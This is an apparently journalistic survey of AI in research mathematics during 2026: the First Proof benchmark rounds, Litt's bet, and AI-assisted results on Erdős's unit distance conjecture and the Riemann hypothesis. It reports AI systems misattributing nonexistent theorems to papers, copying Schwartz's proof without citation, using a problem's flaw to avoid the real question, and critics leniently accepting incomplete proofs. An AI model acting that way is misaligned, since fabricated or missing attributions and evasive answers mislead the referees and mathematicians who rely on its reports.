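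Higher scores do not refute Kolda, because she assumed that the errors would go away. But First Proof could not support her either, since it gave the models finished questions and asked only for answers. OpenAI's model did object to one question. It called Problem 3 badly posed, with some justification, and then used the flaw to avoid the real problem, which is roughly the opposite of what a good collaborator does. On Kolda's own problem, the models had no point of view to offer, yet their answers led her to change her method.

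### Daniel Litt's bet

Daniel Litt had a reputation as a sceptic who pushed back at hype, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), and he had bet money on his opinion. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt posted a thread in March 2025 mocking the idea that AI would soon do everything better than people. In the discussion that followed, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, offered him a bet.

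Besiroglu staked $250 that by 2030 an AI would on its own write a paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt staked $750 against it. At those odds, Litt would expect to profit only if the chance of an AI succeeding was below one in four. He thought AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by then, but was quite unlikely to produce one alone.

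In another post from that year, quoted by Willison (2025), Litt called an Olympiad gold medal immensely impressive but asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon", and answered, "Obviously not." Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, he wrote, while good research takes months or years. He suspected AI would have trouble with long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data.

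When the First Proof solutions came out, Litt said he had expected "maybe two to three" clearly correct solutions from public models. Public models did about as well as he expected, but the company systems did better. In an essay published on 20 February, he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet. Howlett reported that First Proof inspired the essay, but Litt had already been shortening his timelines for a year.

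Litt also explains in the essay why he wasn't worried. He imagined a library, written by superintelligent AIs, that contains every possible proof. He thought mathematicians who walked in would be thrilled and get straight to work, even though they could prove nothing new, because their job is to understand things. That is a good answer for anyone who does mathematics to understand it, but it offers less comfort to a young researcher whose career depends on proving something first. Litt himself told Howlett that the profession's institutions were not adapting.

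He conceded the bet in August, less than 18 months after making it. OpenAI had just announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open problems. Willison (2026) reports that nobody had made progress on the main question in each for at least a decade, and that each solution cost under $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices. However, OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. According to Liu, some researchers suspected that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

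No AI had yet met the terms of the bet, but Litt expected one to do so very soon. He told Be Giant that he had been wrong to expect slower progress and to assume that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models did excellent work in "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". They still lacked many human skills, but their extensive knowledge often compensated.

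In a September interview, *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), Litt said the models were still weak at intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions. The last two closely match the parts of research that Williams said First Proof had left out. Litt had changed his mind about how well AI would prove things, but he still agreed with the organizers on the rest.

### What happened later in 2026

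In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n, as it does for the best grids. OpenAI announced that its model had found an infinite family of arrangements that do substantially better.

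The Decoder reported that Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have accepted the proof for the *Annals* "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Litt calls the proof the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself". This implies that he had valued the First Proof solutions mainly as a sign of what was coming.

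On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the result.

Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. Howlett's August article, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, was correct at the time. A week before the proof came out, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

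### Which predictions have been tested

| Statement from February or March 2026 | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Armstrong: AI tools are already changing mathematics | Correct |
| Litt: he will lose his bet | He conceded, though no AI paper has clearly met the terms |
| Hairer: no language model has produced a genuinely new idea | Out of date |
| Abouzaid: correct AI proofs resemble 19th-century mathematics | Wrong about the tools, still apt about the lack of insight |
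| Hairer: mathematics is "safe" | Untested |
| Kolda: AI will not replace mathematicians | Untested |
| Litt: in five years he will be doing his best work | Untested until 2031 |

Hairer was describing what he had seen by February, and later results have made his account out of date. The unit distance proof applied algebraic number theory to a geometry problem, and Liu writes that many mathematicians think the method is novel enough for a top journal. Even if the model only combined existing tools in a new way, many admired human proofs do the same. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end, with tens of suggestions that left him in awe. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so his account of who did what should be read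 with some caution.

Only half of Abouzaid's complaint applies to the same proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so the complaint about 19th-century tools doesn't apply. But a reader of the proof gets even less sense of the whole than Howlett described in his podcast, because Alpöge released it only as code, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

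Two pieces of AI work have come close to meeting the terms of Litt's bet. The unit distance model worked alone and reached the standard of the *Annals*, but Litt told Be Giant that the bet was about number theory. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis was in number theory, but an expert guided it for months. This fits Litt's 2025 prediction that AI would probably be involved in such a paper before it could write one alone.

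The untested predictions are about people's careers, and ten months is too short to judge them. Meanwhile, opinion has become more divided. Liu writes that a mathematician argued in August for total opposition to AI in mathematics, and that an Association for Human Mathematics was founded in September.

### Terence Tao on what a proof is for

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, published in August, Tao (2026) singles out First Proof as evidence of what AI can do, writing that most other evidence comes from uncontrolled tests. He cites the second batch, where systems built on public models earned a passing grade on seven of ten problems for tens to hundreds of dollars each. That result also makes Howlett's worry about the companies' lead look less serious.

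Tao then sets the question of capability aside. He asks readers to assume that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research tasks, and to consider what mathematicians want from a solved problem. He describes five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. The authors explain it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory that students learn.

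In the past, success at the first stage usually led to success at the others, so mathematicians could reward whoever solved a problem first. AI speeds up the first two stages much more than the last two, and Tao expects proofs to pile up in between. In a small example from the first batch, OpenAI's attempts took a week to produce, and experts needed at least as long to work out which were right.

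Tao agrees with Hairer that AI proofs cover the interesting steps too quickly, and adds that a proof can also be too polished. Readers can tell where the difficulty lies from a human author's awkward remark or unusually careful lemma, and a proof with these smoothed away is hard to learn from, even though it is easy to read.

Williams and Kolda had emphasized the work that comes before a proof, but Tao is concerned with whether people understand the proof afterward. He warned that mathematicians might soon face an important theorem whose proof a computer had checked but nobody understood. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has checked it. Three months later, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis became the test case. The proof is correct, but Torres reports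 that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to extract its ideas.

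## The refereed rounds of June and October 2026

First Proof ran two more batches of ten problems in 2026, under rules that addressed most of the complaints about the first. Seven of the June problems and all ten of the October problems received an acceptable proof from at least one AI system.

Four of the original organizers (Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams) ran these rounds through a new nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation.

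### What the organizers changed

| First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|
| Participants ran their own systems, so nobody could verify that the systems had worked alone | The organizers ran every system themselves, once |
| Companies used unreleased systems | Only models that any member of the public could use by 28 May 2026 |
| Participants had about a week and could step in | 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human input |
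| Participants chose which answers to release | The organizers published every answer, log and harness |
| Companies found their own judges | About 30 referees, who did not know which system had written a proof |
| No grading scheme | Four grades, the top two of which counted as a pass |
| Costs mostly unknown | A dollar cost for every system |

Abouzaid and colleagues gave each system a fresh rented computer and a file with the ten problems, then collected whatever it had written when it finished or ran out of time. They call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed". It could not be fully guaranteed because every system had to send queries over the internet to models run by the AI companies.

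The problems' authors suggested specialists as referees, and the organizers recruited three for each problem. Each proof was given an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and assigned to two or three referees. The referees met at Harvard for two days and rated each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected.

Referees who were unsure about an error asked themselves whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the correction. If so, they counted the revision as minor. The seven experts who disagreed about Problem 8 of the first batch had no such rule.

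The only gap in the blinding was that the four editors, who made the final decisions, could see which system had written each proof. They published the referees' reports and their own reasoning, so outsiders can look for favouritism.

The organizers also screened the problems more carefully. A specialist checked each human solution, and the authors tried their problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. The organizers dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from published work. None of the three models solved any of the final ten problems.

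### What the public-model rule excludes

Castelvecchi's Nature article *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) reported that the rule kept out Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It would also have excluded the model OpenAI used in February. Moskowitz reported in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that companies offered their internal models for testing, but the organizers turned them down. Williams said that a public service for mathematicians had to test models that mathematicians could use.

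The rule also requires developers to let First Proof publish their harnesses, so a company that wants to keep its methods secret cannot take part. OpenAI was the only large AI company to enter in June.

Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge mathematician who had found the February results disappointing, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see internal models tested, to learn "where the actual frontier currently is". His complaint is fair. An internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture weeks before the June results, so the scores were probably well below what the best systems could do. The rule also prevented anyone from checking DeepMind's claim of autonomy by running Aletheia under supervision. But the scores, unlike OpenAI's and DeepMind's February results, do show how well systems that mathematicians could buy performed.

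### The second batch

| System | Developers | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich, Aarhus University and an independent researcher | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, with one prompt per problem | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton University | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 (estimate) |

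There were 39 solutions instead of 40 because repeated errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6. The editors passed 17, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. They considered only five essentially flawless.

The UCLA harness, whose principal investigators include Terence Tao, cost 41 times as much as GPT-5.5 Pro alone and passed the same five problems. Castelvecchi ranks it second, ahead of OpenAI's entry, but the two tied on the editors' verdicts. Software faults corrupted at least four of Momus's calls, so its score is a poor measure of either the harness or Gemini.

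ProofCouncil was the only harness to pass more problems than GPT-5.5 Pro. It spent $951 on Problem 4 and still failed it. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Abouzaid worries that future grant proposals will contain large budgets for buying computation from technology companies.

### How ProofCouncil works

Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, describe a loop between two copies of GPT-5.5 Pro.

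1. One copy, the author, writes a proof. It also keeps a file of notes on failed attempts and partial results.
2. The other copy, the critic, looks for gaps and errors, and the author revises.
3. When the author is stuck, it can put a question to a "council" of GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer separately. It can also ask another agent to run calculations.
4. Every three rounds, a new critic with no memory of the earlier discussion takes over. ProofCouncil marks a proof as solved only if a fresh critic accepts it too.

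On Problem 10, the regular critic accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, and the fresh critic rejected them all. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports similar leniency in another harness tested on the same ten problems. Agents that reviewed their own work rejected only 3 of 831 claims. A separate reviewer then rejected 20 of the 206 accepted claims it checked.

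ProofCouncil's critics still made mistakes, both in accepting proofs and in rejecting them. One accepted a proof of Problem 8 that cited papers for a claim those papers do not contain. On Problem 3, the critic rejected every version of an answer that the referees later passed. The problem asked for every value of a probability p at which a certain inequality holds, and ProofCouncil settled only some of them. The human solution is also partial, so the referees had reason to be lenient.

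The team prepared by asking mathematicians, mainly at ETH Zurich, for open problems, and received 30. The mathematicians who had sent the problems reviewed 21 of the answers and judged five to be complete solutions. No reviewer found a false proof of the stated problem, but two answers solved easier versions.

### A new proof for Problem 5

June's Problem 5 concerns an equation for a quantity that spreads along a line like heat while random noise disturbs it everywhere. The equation also includes an infinitely strong push that acts only where the quantity is exactly zero. The question was whether the system can have more than one invariant distribution, a distribution of states that does not change over time.

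Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti had proved that it cannot. They spent four to five weeks on the proof and wrote that the push was too irregular for the classical methods.

ProofCouncil found a way to use a classical method. It first bounded the total effect of the push with a stochastic sewing lemma, a tool for controlling a sum of many small random contributions. This let it treat the push as a small disturbance of the ordinary noisy heat equation, whose invariant distribution is Gaussian. It then used a standard comparison to show that any event with probability zero under that Gaussian distribution also has probability zero for the disturbed system at any later time, which implies uniqueness.

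The human authors had also used a sewing lemma, but in a different way, and ProofCouncil's intermediate result is somewhat stronger than theirs. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof, which cost $313, essentially flawless.

GPT-5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof of Problem 5. It cited a theorem that holds "almost everywhere" as though it held everywhere, and that difference was the problem's main difficulty. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

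### Four failures on Problem 4

Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked about maps from one four-dimensional box to another. The map covers the second box once, in a precise sense, and never enlarges the area of a surface. Let R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>4</sub> be the sides of the first box from shortest to longest, and S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>4</sub> those of the second. Solvers had to find a constant k > 0 such that, if R<sub>1</sub> ≤ kS<sub>1</sub>, then at least one of these holds:

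R<sub>3</sub>R<sub>4</sub> > kS<sub>3</sub>S<sub>4</sub>

R<sub>1</sub>R<sub>2</sub>R<sub>3</sub>R<sub>4</sub> > kS<sub>1</sub>S<sub>2</sub><sup>1/2</sup>S<sub>3</sub><sup>3/2</sup>S<sub>4</sub>

Such a map cannot enlarge volume either, so the first box must have at least the volume of the second. The second inequality can be a much stronger condition than this volume bound, because S<sub>3</sub> may be much longer than S<sub>2</sub>.

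The editors rejected all four answers, which failed in different ways:

- GPT-5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem.
- The UCLA harness proved a weaker result that follows from standard facts.
- Momus started from two false inequalities. Multiplying every side by c multiplies one half of each inequality by c⁴ and the other half by c⁵, so neither can hold at every scale.
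- ProofCouncil made some real progress, reduced the problem to another inequality that it could not prove, and said so clearly.

Guth estimated that he had spent a third of his working time on the result for about two weeks. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, but were not necessarily harder.

### The uncited paper behind Problem 2

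Problem 2 was much closer to published work. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half-twist. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with flat triangles that stretch in some directions and shrink in others. His theorem did not cover this version, so a solver had to invent a new proof or realize that Schwartz's could be adapted.

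Three systems adapted material from Schwartz's paper. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line and used his terms and labels (B, T, D and H) without citing him. The UCLA harness did much the same, though it cited two much older papers on the subject. GPT-5.5 Pro cited Schwartz, but not for the half of the proof it took from him. One referee, apparently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited when the older papers were.

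All three proofs passed. Abouzaid and colleagues had told the referees that a correct and comprehensible solution needed at most minor revisions, however bad its citations. They thought, though, that ProofCouncil's borrowing would probably get a human author rejected at once. Some people had expected a stricter rule, including Gilbert, who wrote in *First Proof, Second Proof* on the day of the results that proofs "have to get citations correct". This rule was also more lenient than the definition on the project's website in February, which made proper citation part of a solution.

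### Six or seven, four or five

Published accounts of the June scores differ. The editors passed six of ProofCouncil's answers and five of GPT-5.5 Pro's. Scientific American reports "six or seven" for ProofCouncil and "four to five" for GPT-5.5 Pro because some answers were close to the boundary between minor and major revisions.

Most of the other differences come from Problem 6, the one ProofCouncil could not answer. Its main model, GPT-5.5 Pro, solved that problem, and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on all the others. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too, for a total of seven correct answers. In its October announcement, First Proof (2026) seems to use that figure, since it describes ProofCouncil's nine correct answers as two more than in the previous batch.

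Schmitt and colleagues exclude Problem 6 for both systems, so ProofCouncil scores six of nine and GPT-5.5 Pro scores four of nine. This comparison is reasonable, especially since GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry. The better totals for the individual systems are six for ProofCouncil and five for GPT-5.5 Pro, because they count only proofs that referees read.

### The third batch

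The organizers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, and the referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on the 8th and 9th. This time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models each system used.

| System | Models | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and three others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra, called once per problem | 7 |
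| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a problem counted as solved if the referees' scores averaged at least 0.5. A blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero, while a wrong proof could score below zero. If a wrong proof loses as much as a right one gains, a system should submit a proof only when the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

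Siege submitted nothing for five problems and passed three of the other five. A blank adds no more to the number of passes than a wrong proof does, so the count doesn't reflect this restraint. DeepMind had made a similar case for Aletheia giving no answer to four problems in February.

ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, so the two extra problems ProofCouncil passed cost about $1,850. Both systems were cheaper than their June predecessors. Again, a harness did not always improve results. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed three fewer problems than the model did alone.

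Citations had improved but were still often inadequate. The referees found them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil's writing was uneven. Four of its solutions received full marks for exposition, but about a third had a negative average, according to *From Solvers to Research*.

### The open-weight system

The October round was the first to include an open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which ran in a harness called Humanize. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a mathematician who uses one does not depend on a company's prices or decisions. Every proof submitted by Kimi K3 contained major errors, and the run cost about $2,000.

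The referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model available in December 2025 and one of the two that the organizers tested in February. That would put it about ten months behind. First Proof contrasts this with the lag of roughly four months that Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May.

The gap is large, but one entry is not enough to determine how much of it comes from the model. The organizers did not run Kimi K3 without the harness, and MerLean's result suggests that a harness can lower a score. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, the three systems with the highest scores could also search the web, while Humanize and Siege ran without web search.

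### Who pays

The first batch had no funding. For the second, the organizers asked for donations from the companies whose systems they were considering testing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave money, though Anthropic did not enter a system until October. Google's philanthropic arm Google.org and the US defence research agency DARPA also supported the third batch, as did two funds that had supported the second.

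The organizers state several safeguards:

- The companies' donations are unrestricted and pay for scientific and outreach work, such as creating problems and assessing solutions.
- The editors and the foundation's directors receive none of the money. Referees receive modest research funding.
- Authors of the June problems promised not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026.
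- The foundation publishes full reports of its expenses.

These are sensible rules, and the results show no obvious favour to donors. Anthropic's entry passed only three problems in October, and an academic team beat OpenAI in both rounds. But unlike in February, the project now relies partly on money from companies whose products it grades. Blind refereeing and published reports protect individual verdicts from donor influence better than they protect decisions about the rules, such as which models to admit.

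### What can be compared across the batches

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Standard for success | No official standard | At most minor revisions | Average score of at least 0.5 |
| Best result for a public model without a harness | 2 (best of several answers) | 5 | 7 |

The bottom row probably shows steady progress. The limit on proof length rose each round, the later models got no choice between several attempts, and the cost fell between June and October. But a page limit is a poor measure of difficulty. June's Problem 7 took its authors only a few hours, and all four systems solved it.

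With only ten problems in each batch, the difference between five and seven could also easily be due to chance. *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

Comparisons within a batch are more reliable, since every system had the same problems and referees. ProofCouncil did better than its main model did alone in both rounds, which is reasonable evidence that its method helps. But it also used other models, so the author-critic loop may not account for all of the improvement.

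Running new systems on old problems does not give a clean comparison either. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that in September its harness, Ansatz, solved nine of the June problems, including Guth's, and part of the tenth. Ansatz used a newer model and had no web access, but the solutions could have been in the model's training data. An operator also intervened before Ansatz solved Guth's problem, and AI models graded the answers, so its score is not comparable with ProofCouncil's six.

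Adamczewski and Bloom give every model the same unsolved problems and the same budget of $300 per problem, so changes in the questions don't affect their comparison. First Proof could get part of that benefit by running an older model on each new batch.

The organizers plan a fourth batch for the first half of January 2027. They will test open-weight models separately from the leading companies' models, to find out how the open-weight ones fail.
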